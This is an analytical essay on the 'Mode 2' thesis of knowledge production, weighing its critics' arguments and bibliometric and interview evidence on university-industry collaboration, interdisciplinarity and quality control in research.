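Jacob thought that *Re-Thinking Science* had conceded too much to the critics. She was referring to a remark that one account of recent changes, a theory of the knowledge society, supports the idea that the organisation of research has changed radically but "offers little support for the assertion that core epistemologies and methodologies are also changing". Because the remark concerns only that theory, it is weak evidence that the authors had given up the claim.

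Jacob's objection to the supposed concession matters more, because it also applies to Weingart. She argued that the concession forces people to accept that the epistemology of science is "hermetically sealed off" from how people organise research, although many studies of science had found the opposite. Her own examples concern careers. Universities were replacing permanent posts with successive contracts of three to five years, and even tenured scientists had to take on contract research to pay their doctoral students. These changes might well make researchers more cautious or hurried, but Jacob does not show that they changed what counts as a good result.

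The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina had a better example. Mayntz and Schimank report her finding that a biological research group's budget helped determine which animals it used in its experiments. The choice between mice and rats significantly affected the results and the theoretical arguments based on them. Money therefore influenced the content of the knowledge as well as the choice of topic. But the group could presumably have judged results from either animal by the same standards, so a defender of Weingart can accept the example.

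Outsiders have also sometimes influenced the standards themselves. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists learned enough about clinical trials to argue with the scientists who ran them. They pressed regulators to accept a rise in a patient's immune-cell count as evidence that a drug worked, instead of waiting to see who survived. In 1991 the American regulator approved a new AIDS drug partly on this basis. But medical researchers could still test the new standard. The large Concorde trial soon found that early treatment with the drug AZT raised cell counts without clearly prolonging patients' lives.

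Jacob is right that the core is not sealed off. The AIDS case also counts against the idea that the core is empty, because the trial gave researchers a reason to distrust the new measure regardless of who had supported it. The best version of Weingart's claim is that political and social pressure can change standards of evidence, but scientists can still find out whether the new standards mislead them.

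*Mode 2 and the tension between excellence and utility* examines working life research in Sweden, where government policy favoured letting interested groups set the research agenda. Universities opposed this, and both sides used "scientific quality" as a proxy for their own views on who should govern science. A complaint about low quality in a policy-related field may therefore be partly a complaint about who is in charge, including when it comes from critics of Mode 2.

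But Jacob's objection does not support the claim that Mode 2 changes what counts as knowledge. If organisation has always influenced standards, it did so in Mode 1 too, so its influence alone is not evidence of anything new. Mayntz and Schimank complain that the sociologists who documented such influences usually studied one laboratory, discovery or controversy at a time, and so had nothing to compare it with. Testing the claim would require comparing similar research in the two modes to see whether the standards differ.

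### How much of the thesis the argument limits

Weingart's argument is strongest against the claim in *The New Production of Knowledge* that Mode 2 is spreading across all of science and technology. Evidence from biosafety or climate research can't support that claim if those fields changed for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Supporting it requires evidence from fields that governments rarely consult.

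But some of the main examples in the Mode 2 thesis are not policy-related in Weingart's sense. Engineers who design a hypersonic aircraft may work for a government, but they are not advising it on a disputed risk. Companies want designed materials because they can sell them. The scientification of politics explains little about either case, so Weingart needs a different argument, such as the historical argument that this kind of industrial research is old.

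Weingart's later work also describes changes well outside policy-related research. In his farewell lecture, he said that researchers in molecular biology and biomedicine had often lost control of their results to their universities' patent offices. He thought that performance indicators were affecting science as a whole, including academic careers. These observations show that the organisation of research was changing in many fields at once, though not that scientists had adopted new standards of evidence. His argument that the change is confined to policy-related research is therefore more convincing for public disputes over expertise than for changes in funding and management.

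The category of policy-related research can also grow quickly. In the Elephant in the Lab interview *Between societal relevance and autonomy*, Weingart observed that experts became involved in political decisions almost immediately during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many virologists had probably not thought of their field as political a few months earlier. Sabine Maasen, who has written books with Weingart, describes scientific expertise spreading into virtually every area of policy. If governments keep consulting scientists on more subjects, then by Weingart's own explanation more fields will come to look like Mode 2.

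Weingart can therefore accept the more modest version of the thesis, in which Mode 2 is growing alongside Mode 1. On his argument, the Mode 2 label can describe fields where scientists, officials and the public argue over both the problem and the answer. But his argument gives no reason to assume that a field is one of these because it is new or useful, so anyone who wants to apply the label to another field, including alignment research, would have to examine that field directly.

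## What studies of research systems found

The historical argument and Weingart's argument both leave open how much research has the attributes of Mode 2 and whether that share is growing. *The New Production of Knowledge* gives many examples, but it has almost no data on the five attributes and proposes no way of gathering any. Weingart and Godin criticized this, and Nowotny and colleagues acknowledged that science policy analysts had worried about the evidence. Other researchers have since gathered some of the missing data through counts and interviews.

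### The "reflective essays" reply

Nowotny and colleagues answered that their two books were "reflective essays rather than empirical studies", meant to invent a new language for research as much as to analyse trends in detail. This defence is reasonable if the thesis is read as a suggestion, because somebody has to notice a pattern before anyone can measure it. In 1994 nobody had statistics on, for example, how often scientists consulted the people their work would affect.

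In the introduction to their 1994 book, Gibbons and colleagues wrote that there was "sufficient empirical evidence" that a distinct set of practices was beginning to emerge, and they called changes in practice the "empirical starting point" of their enquiry. These are empirical claims, and they need evidence whether they appear in an essay or a statistical report.

In the introduction, Gibbons and colleagues also suggested that the new trends were most common among the leaders of each field. They added that about 5 per cent of scientists seem to make most of the advances, so a trend among the leaders deserves attention even if most scientists have not adopted it. Someone could test the claim about leaders by identifying them in some independent way and finding out whether they work differently from everyone else.

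Nowotny and colleagues also defended the thesis by saying that the idea of Mode 2 implies that traditional scholarly publications can't capture it with authority, which made it difficult to defend in academic terms. This is much less convincing than their first defence. The thesis is about who does research, who pays for it and who judges it, and social scientists have ordinary methods for studying all three. If conventional evidence could not count against the thesis, the book's own examples could not support it either.

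The best version of the reply is that the authors had proposed an idea and left others to test it. Hessels and van Lente accepted this in their 2008 review, writing that the trends ["require further empirical efforts"]. For some years, few people did this work. Jacob cited a search by Behrens and Gray, who found only four empirical studies of cooperative research in five years of leading journals on science policy, evaluation and higher education. Most of the existing evidence comes from counting journal papers.

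### Universities and the other sites

In *The Place of Universities in the System of Knowledge Production*, Godin and Gingras (2000) tested the book's prediction that universities would become "only a part, perhaps only a small part" of the sector that produces knowledge. (The book's introduction is more cautious and calls them still a major player.) They took every article, review and note with a Canadian address from the Science Citation Index, a database of scientific journal papers that includes the authors' addresses, and sorted the addresses by type of organisation. They counted a paper that a university and a company wrote together once for each. The fullest account of their figures is in French, in their *L'impact de la recherche en collaboration et le rôle des universités*.

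| | 1980 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| All Canadian papers | 15,774 | 25,666 |
| Papers with a university address | 75.0% | 81.9% |
| Papers with a federal government address | 15.6% | 13.1% |
| Papers with a hospital address | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| Papers with a company address | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| Company papers written with a university | 21.6% | 42.5% |
| Government papers written with a university | 17.5% | 36.8% |

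Research did spread to more sites. The number of papers with a company address doubled, and the number with a hospital address increased by almost three quarters. But organisations outside universities increasingly published with universities. The number of papers with no university address rose by only 18 per cent in fifteen years, from 3,936 to 4,658, while the total number of papers rose by 63 per cent.

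The increase from 75 to 82 per cent probably exaggerates the universities' gain, because any type of organisation becomes more likely to appear on a paper as papers list more organisations. A fairer measure is the universities' share of all appearances by organisations, which was 67 per cent in 1980 and 68 per cent in 1995. On that measure the universities roughly held their position, which still contradicts the prediction for published science.

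A defender of the thesis can object that Godin and Gingras counted only published papers. On Gibbons and colleagues' account, Mode 2 results spread mostly outside journals, so a consultant's report or a company's secret process could be Mode 2 research and never appear in the database. Godin and Gingras replied that every sector was becoming more visible in the database, and that organisations of all kinds try to publish in the best journals they can. The second point is doubtful for companies, which often have reasons to keep results secret. Companies carry out most research and development in rich countries, yet they appeared on fewer than 5 per cent of Canadian papers. The finding that universities remained central therefore applies to published research, and nobody knows how much of the rest resembles Mode 2.

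Collaboration also varied by field. In 1995, 33 per cent of university papers in clinical medicine had a partner from another sector, compared with 7 per cent in chemistry and under 3 per cent in mathematics. Clinical medicine accounted for nearly half of all university papers with such a partner. Much of its collaboration reflects the long-standing tie between medical schools and their teaching hospitals, and a paper by a single doctor who listed both addresses could count as a collaboration. The variation between fields supports Weingart's warning against generalising from a few fields to the whole of science, although clinical medicine is not one of his policy-related fields.

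British figures follow a similar pattern. Sylvan Katz, Diana Hicks, Margaret Sharp and Ben Martin, the critic who thinks universities may be returning to an older balance, studied British papers in the same database. Times Higher Education's *Collaboration sweeps research* (1995) reported their finding that the share of papers by authors from more than one institution rose from 28 per cent in 1981 to 40 per cent in 1991. In *Science policy for a highly collaborative science system* (1996), Hicks and Katz expected this share to pass half by the turn of the century. The share of British papers with a university address also rose, from 59 per cent in 1981 to 64 per cent in 1994, according to figures from Hicks and Katz that Godin and Gingras cite.

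More than 2,000 firms published at least one British paper during the 1980s, but only 11 per cent of them published more than one a year, and most published only once. Counting the organisations that took part would therefore make research look much more widely distributed across sites than counting who did most of the published work.

In *Does university-industry collaboration adversely affect university research?*, Hicks and Hamilton found that the number of US papers with both a university and a company address more than doubled between 1981 and 1994, while the number from a single university grew by 14 per cent. Still, only 5 per cent of universities' scientific papers in 1995 had a company partner, while about a quarter of companies' papers had a university partner.

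These studies mainly address whether the attributes of Mode 2 exist and are spreading, and they cover only one attribute, the diversity of sites. They can't establish reflexivity. A chemist from a drug company may help write a paper without anyone having thought about the patients. A patients' group may also change the design of a trial even though none of its members becomes an author. Counts that begin around 1980 also can't settle whether Mode 2 is new.

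Godin and Gingras also looked at the 100 most productive Canadian researchers, which provides a rough test of the claim about leaders. Forty-nine of them collaborated with industry. These researchers published 682 papers in 1995, compared with 593 by the others, so productive scientists were clearly not avoiding companies. But only 4.7 per cent of their papers had an industrial partner. A scientist who writes one paper in twenty with a company has added something to a university career and has hardly left it. Godin and Gingras concluded that the same people generally do both collaborative and basic research, which makes it harder to sort scientists into two modes. (Productivity is also a poor measure of leadership, since the scientist with the most papers need not have the best ideas.)

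### Whether collaboration kept growing

Collaboration between universities and other organisations did not keep growing everywhere. Purnell (2024), in *Transdisciplinary research*, examined papers from 2013 to 2022 in Dimensions, which has broader coverage than the older index. He counted a paper as academic if at least 20 per cent of its author affiliations were with universities or similar institutions. He counted an academic paper as a collaboration with industry if at least another 20 per cent were with companies, and applied the same threshold to nonprofit organisations and governments.

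The number of papers that academics wrote with industry grew by nearly 40 per cent over the decade, but the total number of academic papers grew faster, so the share with an industrial partner fell by 16 per cent. Papers with nonprofit organisations grew by almost 60 per cent, but their share fell slightly. Papers with government grew by almost 70 per cent, and their share rose by 3 per cent. Someone could truthfully use these figures to report either record levels of collaboration or a decline in how often academics collaborated with companies.

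The claim that Mode 2 is spreading depends on the share, so Purnell's results count against the idea that universities everywhere are moving steadily closer to industry. They do not refute the 1994 book's account of its own time, since collaboration could have risen in the 1980s and 1990s and then levelled off. But levelling off would still fit poorly with Gibbons and colleagues' claim that the change was irreversible.

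The trend also varied by country. The industrial share rose substantially in China and Belgium and fell most steeply in South Korea and Switzerland. Some of the growth in collaboration with "industry" was collaboration with the state. China's largest corporate partner was the State Grid Corporation, whose papers with academics rose from 682 to 3,295. Purnell notes that one could reasonably classify it as part of the government. In Belgium, two organisations produced three quarters of the papers by the eight most active partners in 2022. The database lists one of them, the health institute Sciensano, as a company, but it began as a merger of two public institutes.

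The 20 per cent rule may also have affected the trend. It sensibly excludes a paper with 24 academic affiliations and one from a company. But if academic teams grow while companies keep supplying one or two authors per paper, the companies' share will fall below 20 per cent even though they contribute as much as before. Purnell showed that stricter thresholds reduce the number of collaborations counted, but his results for countries and fields all use the same threshold.

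Purnell's title is also a little misleading. He treats joint work by different kinds of organisation as transdisciplinary research, whereas Gibbons and colleagues required participants to develop a common framework that no single discipline could supply. A university chemist and a company chemist can write a conventional chemistry paper together. Purnell's figures are therefore good evidence of where research is done, but not much evidence of whether it is transdisciplinary.

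### Research across disciplines

Hicks and Katz (1996), in *Where Is Science Going?*, used British papers to test five trends that Gibbons and colleagues or Ziman had described. They found that scientists increasingly worked in networks, at home and abroad. They also found that research "may be becoming more interdisciplinary", though disciplines are harder to count than the author addresses that show collaboration. The data were ambiguous on whether research had become more applied and whether money had become more concentrated.

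They measured interdisciplinarity by the subject labels that the database gives to journals. If a journal has labels from two broad fields, such as biology and chemistry, its papers count as crossing fields. Sandström and Wadskog (2005), in *A Decade after Hicks and Katz*, applied a slightly stricter version of this method to papers from 1982 to 2003. The number of papers in cross-field journals grew by 8.3 per cent a year, and the number in single-field journals by 3.1 per cent. In Britain, cross-field papers rose from about 9 per cent of the total in the mid-1980s to about 16 per cent after 2000.

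Part of this growth came from changes to the database. In the early 1980s about a tenth of the journals had no subject label, so they could not be counted as crossing fields until they were labelled. In the late 1990s the database's owners added new categories, including several for multidisciplinary journals, and the number of cross-field papers jumped in 1998. Sandström and Wadskog thought that Hicks and Katz's own article, which used the labels to measure interdisciplinarity, had probably encouraged the owners to rearrange them.

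The change of labels can't explain all of the growth, because the British share was already 13 per cent from 1992 to 1995. Research between established fields therefore probably did grow. But a biologist and a chemist can publish in a biochemistry journal without creating a framework of their own, and biochemistry is itself a discipline with departments and degrees. A rise in cross-field papers might even mean that new disciplines are forming, which is how Mode 1 has always grown.

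Counting the papers that researchers label as interdisciplinary or transdisciplinary is no better. Sandström and Wadskog found that the number of papers with such words in the title or abstract increased by 250 per cent between 1991 and 2005, while the total number of papers increased by 40 per cent. But as Purnell points out, a paper can mention transdisciplinary research without being an example of it.

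### What earns a researcher credit

Purnell suggested that academics may write fewer papers with outsiders because universities reward them for publishing, and publishing with other academics is quicker and easier. Hessels, van Lente and colleagues had already found something similar by asking scientists about their work. *Changing struggles for relevance in eight fields of natural science* (2011) compared how changes in Dutch institutions had affected research practice. The wider project covered chemistry, biology and agricultural science from 1975 to 2005, and drew on long interviews with 47 academic researchers, interviews with experts and officials, and a study of policy documents, evaluations and research councils' plans.

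The project followed scientists through what sociologists call the credibility cycle. A scientist uses a good reputation to win money, uses the money to collect data, turns the data into arguments and papers, and gains more reputation when colleagues read them. Researchers can then ask at which stage practical usefulness helps. If research had fully moved to Mode 2, usefulness should help at every stage, including when other people judge the results.

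In the Netherlands, scientists came under more pressure over thirty years to show that their work was relevant, both when they applied for money and while they collected data. But practical applications earned them less recognition than before, because evaluators had begun to count papers and citations. A researcher could therefore win a grant by promising something useful, then benefit more from writing an article for other specialists than from delivering it.

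The effect of practical usefulness on researchers' credibility varied by field. *Practical applications as a source of credibility* (2011) compares three fields of Dutch academic chemistry. In catalysis, the study of substances that speed up chemical reactions, ties with industry helped researchers at many stages of the credibility cycle. In environmental chemistry, usefulness helped researchers win funding but did little for their standing among colleagues, and in biochemistry it hardly helped at all. The paper's explanation is that some fields have powerful users who can pay for research with long-term benefits. Chemical companies can fund catalysis research, but the people who benefit from cleaner rivers rarely have a research budget.

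Funders in some fields may not reward promises of relevance. *Institutional factors influencing knowledge production for practice*, an article on research about nonprofit organisations, starts from the view that funding criteria, tenure decisions and journal editors favour theory over practical knowledge. The article presents this as background, not as a finding, so it is weaker evidence than the Dutch interviews.

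The Dutch findings support part of the claim that Mode 2 is spreading, because the context of application became more important when scientists sought money. They count against the bundle claim, because quality control did not move in the same direction. They also count against the idea that practical work had changed what academics recognised as good research. The main weakness is the small sample of forty-seven interviews across eight fields, or about six per field. Later complaints about paperwork and targets may also have affected how people remembered their work in 1975. The policy documents help with this second problem, because they record what funders wanted at the time.

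Jacob studied organisations where one would expect Mode 2 to be strongest. She built composite examples from interviews and web pages at 12 university institutes. These institutes worked across disciplines for outside clients and relied mostly on temporary staff. One composite institute advised policymakers and evaluated university research. All its research money came from individual projects, and its researchers had contracts of three months to a year, regardless of how long the project lasted.

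Institute researchers without tenure had to think about their next job, which might well be in an ordinary university department. The institutes therefore needed good relations with departments, and their staff needed to teach, supervise doctoral students and build a reputation among academics. Jacob thought that even tenured researchers on outside projects tended to choose questions that interested their discipline more than the users of the research, which was one reason funders began to attach conditions to their money.

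Two incidents suggest how much academic reputation still mattered. The management programme with part-time doctoral students wanted to get rid of hierarchy by seniority, and its directors put a recent PhD graduate, whom Jacob calls Michael, in charge of the office. He ordered business cards that described him as research manager and called meetings about his colleagues' projects. They complained to him about broken doors and kept discussing their projects with the directors. The colleagues would accept him as an office manager, but they did not think he had enough experience to lead research. (The directors had also kept the information about money and contracts to themselves, so there were practical reasons to go around him.)

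In the second incident, the policy institute had won a large contract, and one of its project leaders had four research assistants in two years. He then struggled to recruit anyone, because researchers at his level refused to work with him and warned their former doctoral students against doing so. Academics controlled quality effectively here by talking to one another, whereas the client would have found out about the problem later, when the report was late.

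Jacob chose these institutes because they fitted her description of Mode 2, and she accepted a general version of the thesis from the start. Her study therefore can't establish how common such institutes are, whether they are new or whether Mode 2 is spreading. She also left out industrial laboratories and independent government institutes, where academic reputation may matter less. But her study is good evidence that an organisation can have the outward features of Mode 2 while its researchers continue to judge one another much as they would in a department.

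### Looking for a new standard of knowledge

If working with companies had changed what scientists wanted to know or how they judged it, their papers might show it. Many academics feared that such partnerships would push universities towards applied research and lower its quality. Godin and Gingras tested for a shift towards applied research with a scale on which experts had graded journals from 1 (very applied) to 4 (very basic). Papers that universities wrote with other sectors were more applied than papers they wrote alone, but the average for all Canadian university papers was 3.1 in 1980, 1985, 1990 and 1995.

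Hicks and Hamilton obtained almost the same result for the United States. The share of single-university papers in the most basic category was 53 per cent in 1981 and 51 per cent in 1995. Meanwhile, papers that companies wrote alone became more basic. In Canada, the papers that universities wrote with other domestic sectors also moved towards the basic end of the scale, from 2.4 to 2.7. If either side was changing the other, the outside organisations that published seem to have moved towards the universities' kind of research. (The grades belong to journals, however, so a journal could accept more practical papers over the years and keep its old grade.)

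Godin and Gingras also compared impact factors, which measure how often a journal's articles are cited. In 1995, papers written jointly by universities and companies appeared in journals with an average impact factor of 1.4, compared with 2.4 for university papers in general. They attributed most of the gap to engineering, which produced more than a third of the joint papers and has few citations, and concluded that working with industry had not particularly harmed the impact of research. That conclusion is slightly too generous, because although the gap almost disappeared within engineering, joint papers averaged 1.4 against 2.1 in physics and 1.0 against 1.7 in earth sciences.

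These findings are little help in judging whether the standards of evidence changed, since research can become more applied and still follow the same standards. Counting journal papers is also a poor way to look for a new standard, because every research paper in these databases had to satisfy a journal's editors and usually its referees. If people outside universities had begun to accept research on different grounds, most of that research would be missing from the databases.

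The interviews are more useful here because interviewees could have described a different way of judging research. Instead, the Dutch scientists described evaluators who counted papers, and Jacob's researchers worried about their reputation among other academics. By the early 2000s, more kinds of organisation were publishing and collaborating on research than in 1980, and universities were still involved in most of it. If Mode 2 had produced a new standard of knowledge, university researchers could not yet safely rely on it to build a career.

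## Whether the five attributes form one mode

The Dutch interviews count against the claim that the five attributes form one mode, but they cover only eight fields in one country. If the attributes don't form one mode, Mode 2 is five separate trends. Gibbons and colleagues called an attribute a trend if it occurred across a wide range of research and persisted over time. Each trend might still be important, but it would need its own evidence and explanation. For example, evidence that companies publish more with universities would then give no reason to expect researchers to pay more attention to the people their work affects.

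Mode 1 shows how a set of attributes can hold together. In Gibbons and colleagues' account, the members of a discipline choose its judges from people who have already contributed to it. The judges steer researchers towards the problems considered central to the discipline, and researchers who solve those problems become the next judges. One community therefore controls the problems, the people and the standards. Gibbons and colleagues expected the norms of Mode 2 to fit together similarly, but Mode 2 teams are temporary, and the next problem may come with a different client and different criteria. The people in a researcher's network don't decide whose work is good the way a discipline's judges do.

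### The case for separating the trends

Hessels and van Lente concluded in their 2008 review that there was "no compelling reason" for the five attributes to operate together. Much research combines several disciplines for a practical purpose without organisational diversity or a new form of quality control. Suppose heart surgeons and engineers at one university hospital design a better artificial valve. They combine their disciplines to solve a practical problem, but they all work for the same employer, and other surgeons and engineers referee their papers.

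This argument holds even if the attributes are related. In their 2010 article, Hessels and van Lente described them as "interrelated yet independent trends". Working on a practical problem may well make outside partners more likely, but if researchers can easily have one without the other, treating them as parts of one mode is misleading.

MacLean, MacIntosh and Grant found all five attributes together in management research, according to *Modes of knowledge production* (Klangboonkrong, 2015), a doctoral thesis on British academic science. Klangboonkrong considered such cases negligibly rare in the literature, and pointed out that nobody knows how many of the attributes "partial" Mode 2 needs, or how much of each.

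Klangboonkrong also interviewed 18 academics who had founded companies based on their research, and analysed what 72 expert witnesses told British parliamentary committees about science policy. The founders are a good test, because they have to satisfy people outside universities. Even so, Mode 1 remained influential where the demand came from outside. Klangboonkrong's explanation is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which research will turn out to be useful. Customers can judge a finished product, but peer review is the only kind of quality control that funders can apply systematically before the work begins. A context of application therefore doesn't automatically bring its own way of choosing good research. (Academics who speak to politicians about research funding have an obvious reason to defend peer review, and Klangboonkrong accepts that other groups might describe the situation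 differently.)

Some other studies assume that the five attributes occur together, so they can't test that claim. Klangboonkrong describes a comparison by Heimeriks, Van den Besselaar and Frenken that labelled genetics, biotechnology, computer science and information science as Mode 2, and high-energy physics, astrophysics, psychology and literary studies as Mode 1. Such a comparison can show whether the two groups communicate differently, but because each label covers a whole field, it can't show whether geneticists who work on practical problems are also more reflexive.

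Hessels and van Lente also compared Mode 2 with seven other accounts of changes in science, including finalization theory, the Triple Helix and Ziman's idea of "post-academic" science. According to a summary on a seminar blog, *Hessels L. and Lente H. (2008) "Re-thinking new knowledge production"* (2014), they broke the five attributes down into seven changes, more than any rival account covered. Only one rival described a change that Mode 2 left out. They then looked for agreement between the accounts and judged two changes likely: research agendas had turned towards practical relevance, and scientists interacted more with government, industry and other outsiders.

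These two changes correspond roughly to the context of application and the diversity of sites. If all five attributes had arrived together, other observers would probably have noticed the other three as well. But the blog post questions whether agreement among theorists is a good guide, because these two changes were also nearly the only ones with any data behind them, and theorists may have concentrated on what they could measure. Theorists also read one another, so the eight accounts are not independent. The comparison still shows that the thesis combines claims with very different amounts of support.

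### A count that would test the claim

An invented example shows what better evidence would look like. Suppose someone examines 100 research projects and finds each of the five attributes in exactly 50 of them. If the attributes are independent, meaning that a project with one is no more or less likely to have another, the chance of a project having all five is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 32, which is about 3 of the 100 projects. If the attributes always occur together, 50 projects will have all five and the other 50 will have none.

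The table adds an intermediate possibility. In the "two groups" column, the context of application and diverse sites always occur together, and so do transdisciplinarity, reflexivity and wider quality control, but the two groups are independent of each other.

| Attributes in a project | Projects if independent | Projects if two groups | Projects if one bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 25 | 50 |
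| 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 31 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 31 | 25 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 25 | 50 |

If the attributes form two independent groups, 25 projects have all five, eight times the number expected by chance. The research would then contain two smaller bundles, neither of which is Mode 2, though a supporter of the thesis might report the total as a success. The same total could also arise if a little under half of the projects had either all five attributes or none, and the rest combined them at random. Telling these cases apart requires counts for pairs of attributes. With two groups, the context of application occurs with diverse sites in 50 projects but with reflexivity in only 25, exactly as chance predicts. If well under 3 projects had all five attributes, that would suggest that some attributes get in each other's way.

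The result also depends on how common each attribute is. If each occurred in 90 of the 100 projects, about 59 projects would have all five even if the attributes were unrelated, so finding many such projects would not show that the attributes belong together. If each occurred in only 20, a project would have all five by chance about once in 3,000, and even a handful in 100 would be strong evidence that the attributes belong together. The bundle claim is therefore not refuted just because projects with all five are rare in the literature.

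The counts of journal papers can't fill in this table, because none of them measured all five attributes in the same projects. The sample would also have to include projects that, unlike Jacob's institutes, were not chosen for their resemblance to Mode 2. If a funder requires every applicant to have a company partner and a plan for consulting the public, those attributes will occur together in its projects because of the rules. That would show that funders can make attributes occur together, but not that working on practical problems naturally leads to the other attributes.

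Some of the attributes may well occur together in fields such as catalysis, where powerful users pay for research and judge the results, but separately in other fields.

### Shinn's theoretical objection

A good theory could make the bundle claim plausible even before anyone did the counting, by explaining why one attribute should lead to the others. Shinn (2002), in *La Triple Hélice y la Nueva Producción del Conocimiento*, argued that the Mode 2 thesis has no such theory. It does not define its key sociological concepts, and it makes no use of an established account of society such as Durkheim's, Weber's or Luhmann's. (He also thought it resembled a political platform, which is a separate charge.)

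Shinn's main theoretical complaint was that the thesis minimises or denies the differences between universities, companies and the state. A sociologist would use those differences to explain how research works. A company has to sell something and a university awards degrees and academic posts, so a chemist may have good reason to keep a result secret at a company but publish it at a university. If the borders between these organisations have disappeared, it is unclear why their researchers would disagree about what to study or how to judge it. The "diversity of sites" also loses its meaning, because organisations are diverse only if they differ.

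This complaint is somewhat unfair to the 1994 book. Shinn took the book to mean that universities were bound to decline, but its introduction calls them a major player and says that firms, universities and government laboratories will change in different ways and at different speeds. His complaint fits *Re-Thinking Science* better, since that book describes porous borders between state, market, culture and science.

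The thesis also offers a partial explanation for the attributes, which is that the supply of knowledge and the demand for it have grown in parallel. More trained researchers outside universities would explain the diversity of sites, and more demand for specialist knowledge would explain the context of application. But supply and demand do not explain why a team should develop a common theory, or why people outside a discipline should help to judge its results, and these are also the attributes with the least evidence.

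Shinn thought the thesis could be instructive in one area, research with and for communities of sick or disabled people. He mentioned promising work on biotechnology and health care by a group under Joske Bunders in Amsterdam. The claim that the attributes occur together is unusually plausible here because patients can fill several roles at once. They may bring the problem, join the team, object to a treatment's side effects and judge whether it has improved their lives. These overlapping roles are a specific reason for several of the attributes to occur together, and Gibbons and colleagues gave no such reason for science in general.

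### The Triple Helix as an alternative

The Triple Helix model keeps the differences that Shinn thought Mode 2 had erased. Leydesdorff and Meyer explain in *The Triple Helix Model and the Knowledge-Based Economy* that universities may organise regional development and companies may produce new knowledge, but each still has its own main mission, which the law partly defines. The relations between universities, companies and governments form an "overlay" that influences all three. For example, a court treats a patent as legal protection, a company treats it as a source of income, and someone who studies research treats it as a sign of new knowledge.

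In the Triple Helix model, academics who work with companies still belong to universities, so it is unsurprising that they still care about their reputation among other academics. The model therefore explains more easily than Mode 2 why the sites of research can change without changing quality control.

Leydesdorff and Meyer also treat the relationship between trends as an empirical question. They cite Gómez and colleagues' analysis of 65 Spanish universities, in which universities that collaborated more with industry also collaborated more within Spain, but their research tended to be less international. By contrast, Gibbons and colleagues described a growing "global web" connecting many kinds of organisation. In Spain, at least, universities seem to have built international and industrial connections separately.

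In the theoretical part of their model, Leydesdorff and Meyer treat markets, governments and organised research as environments that each select some innovations and reject others. They represent each selection by a factor of (1 − x), where x is the size of a growing system, such as a technology. Two selections give a quadratic curve with one minimum, where development can settle into a stable path. Adding a third gives a cubic curve, which can have a maximum as well as a minimum, so the system may stay on its path or move to a new arrangement.

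This shows why three influences can produce more complicated behaviour than two. But nothing in the algebra identifies the third factor as a university or shows what to measure in a real case. In western Hungary, for example, the carmaker Audi developed its own institute at a local university. Leydesdorff and Meyer describe this as part of one of three innovation systems that formed in the country after communism, but one can understand the case without the cubic curve.

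Shinn had already complained about the large gap between the theory and the case studies. He also thought that Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff kept changing their minds about what the Triple Helix was. They located it within universities in a journal issue of February 2000, and two months later Etzkowitz told a conference in Rio de Janeiro that it was embodied in incubators, organisations that help new companies start. They had also begun to write of an "endless transition", in which even small changes inside a university could count. Shinn reasonably asked whether anything remained of the new entity the model had originally described.

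Shinn made two further criticisms of Mode 2 and the Triple Helix. First, both neglected national settings, although European countries still competed over science. Britain and France, for example, disagreed about where to build a new particle accelerator and ended up with one each. Second, both treated the borders between institutions as fixed features that either exist or don't. Shinn preferred to follow people who cross those borders, such as the makers of general-purpose instruments like the ultracentrifuge. These makers design a device at some distance from any particular customer, help users in science and industry adapt it, and then return to their own work.

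Leydesdorff and Meyer's later account handles national differences better, as the Spanish and Hungarian examples show. But because it allows integration to prevail at one time and differentiation at another, it is hard to think of a finding that would count against the model as a whole. Even so, Shinn thought that the Triple Helix, unlike Mode 2, had produced a serious research programme with many case studies.

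### The modes as ideal types

One can try to defend the two modes as ideal types, Max Weber's term for deliberately simplified models used to compare real cases, none of which has to match the model fully. Economists use perfect competition this way. No real market has perfectly informed buyers, but the model helps to show what difference poor information makes. The 1994 introduction partly supports this reading, because it calls the purpose of the two modes "essentially heuristic", meaning that they are an aid to understanding.

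If Mode 2 is an ideal type, a project that lacks reflexivity is not a counterexample. Comparing a project with the five attributes may even be useful because it draws attention to what the project lacks, such as reflexivity in the case of synthetic indigo.

But this defence gives up the historical claim. In their handbook entry *Mode 2*, Langemeyer and Zimpelmann interpret the modes mainly as ideal types, and they point out that a diagnosis based on idealised opposites does not come from empirical or historical study. They add that whether Mode 2 has emerged depends on whether Mode 1 ever existed. A model can be helpful without having emerged at any particular time, but Gibbons and colleagues wrote that Mode 2 was emerging, spreading and irreversible, which only actual research practices can be.

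Different writers can also construct different ideal types under the same name. Langemeyer and Zimpelmann write that Mode 2 stops once people have implemented a practical solution, whereas Gibbons and colleagues thought a solution could become the starting point for further advances. Since no real case has to match an ideal type, it is hard to see how evidence could settle which description is right.

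Mode 1 is also easy to caricature. Langemeyer and Zimpelmann report a complaint by Hack that supporters of Mode 2 describe traditional science as if it lacked reflection, although scientists have always checked their reasoning for mistakes. The complaint only partly applies, because the reflexivity in the Mode 2 thesis concerns the social consequences of research. But it is a fair warning against assuming that Mode 1 scientists never thought about those consequences.

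A defender could reply that no project fits Mode 2 perfectly, but that research as a whole has moved closer to it. This is again a historical claim, and testing it requires measurements at two times and a rule for combining the five attributes. Dutch research moved closer to Mode 2 in what funders demanded but further away in how evaluators judged the results, so whether it moved closer overall depends on how much weight each attribute gets. The weights would be irrelevant only if the attributes rose and fell together, which is the bundle claim.

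## The charge that Mode 2 is advocacy presented as description

A simplified model of research can help people compare real projects, but it can also serve as a plan. Godin and Shinn thought the Mode 2 thesis was a plan, and that Gibbons and colleagues were recommending a way of organising science while claiming to report a trend.

Critics often run four accusations together here, although each needs different evidence.

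| Accusation | Evidence it needs | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The authors had an interest in the thesis | Their posts and their funding | Readers should check the book's examples more carefully |
| The text moves from "is" to "ought" | Passages that give advice on the strength of the trend alone | The advice needs a separate argument |
| The description helped to cause what it describes | Decisions people made because of the thesis, and later changes in research | Growth of Mode 2 after 1994 is not independent confirmation |
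| The thesis spread because it suited its audience | Who used it and why, compared with similar ideas that did not spread | Its popularity is not a reason to believe it |

Even if all four accusations were true, Mode 2 could still exist and be spreading.

### The authors' posts and their sponsor

Shinn supported the first accusation with the careers of three of the six authors. Gibbons advised many governments on science policy. Limoges had long been a senior official in Quebec's science administration, and Nowotny had run institutes for advanced study in Budapest and Vienna. (She was also a professor in Zurich, which is an ordinary academic post.)

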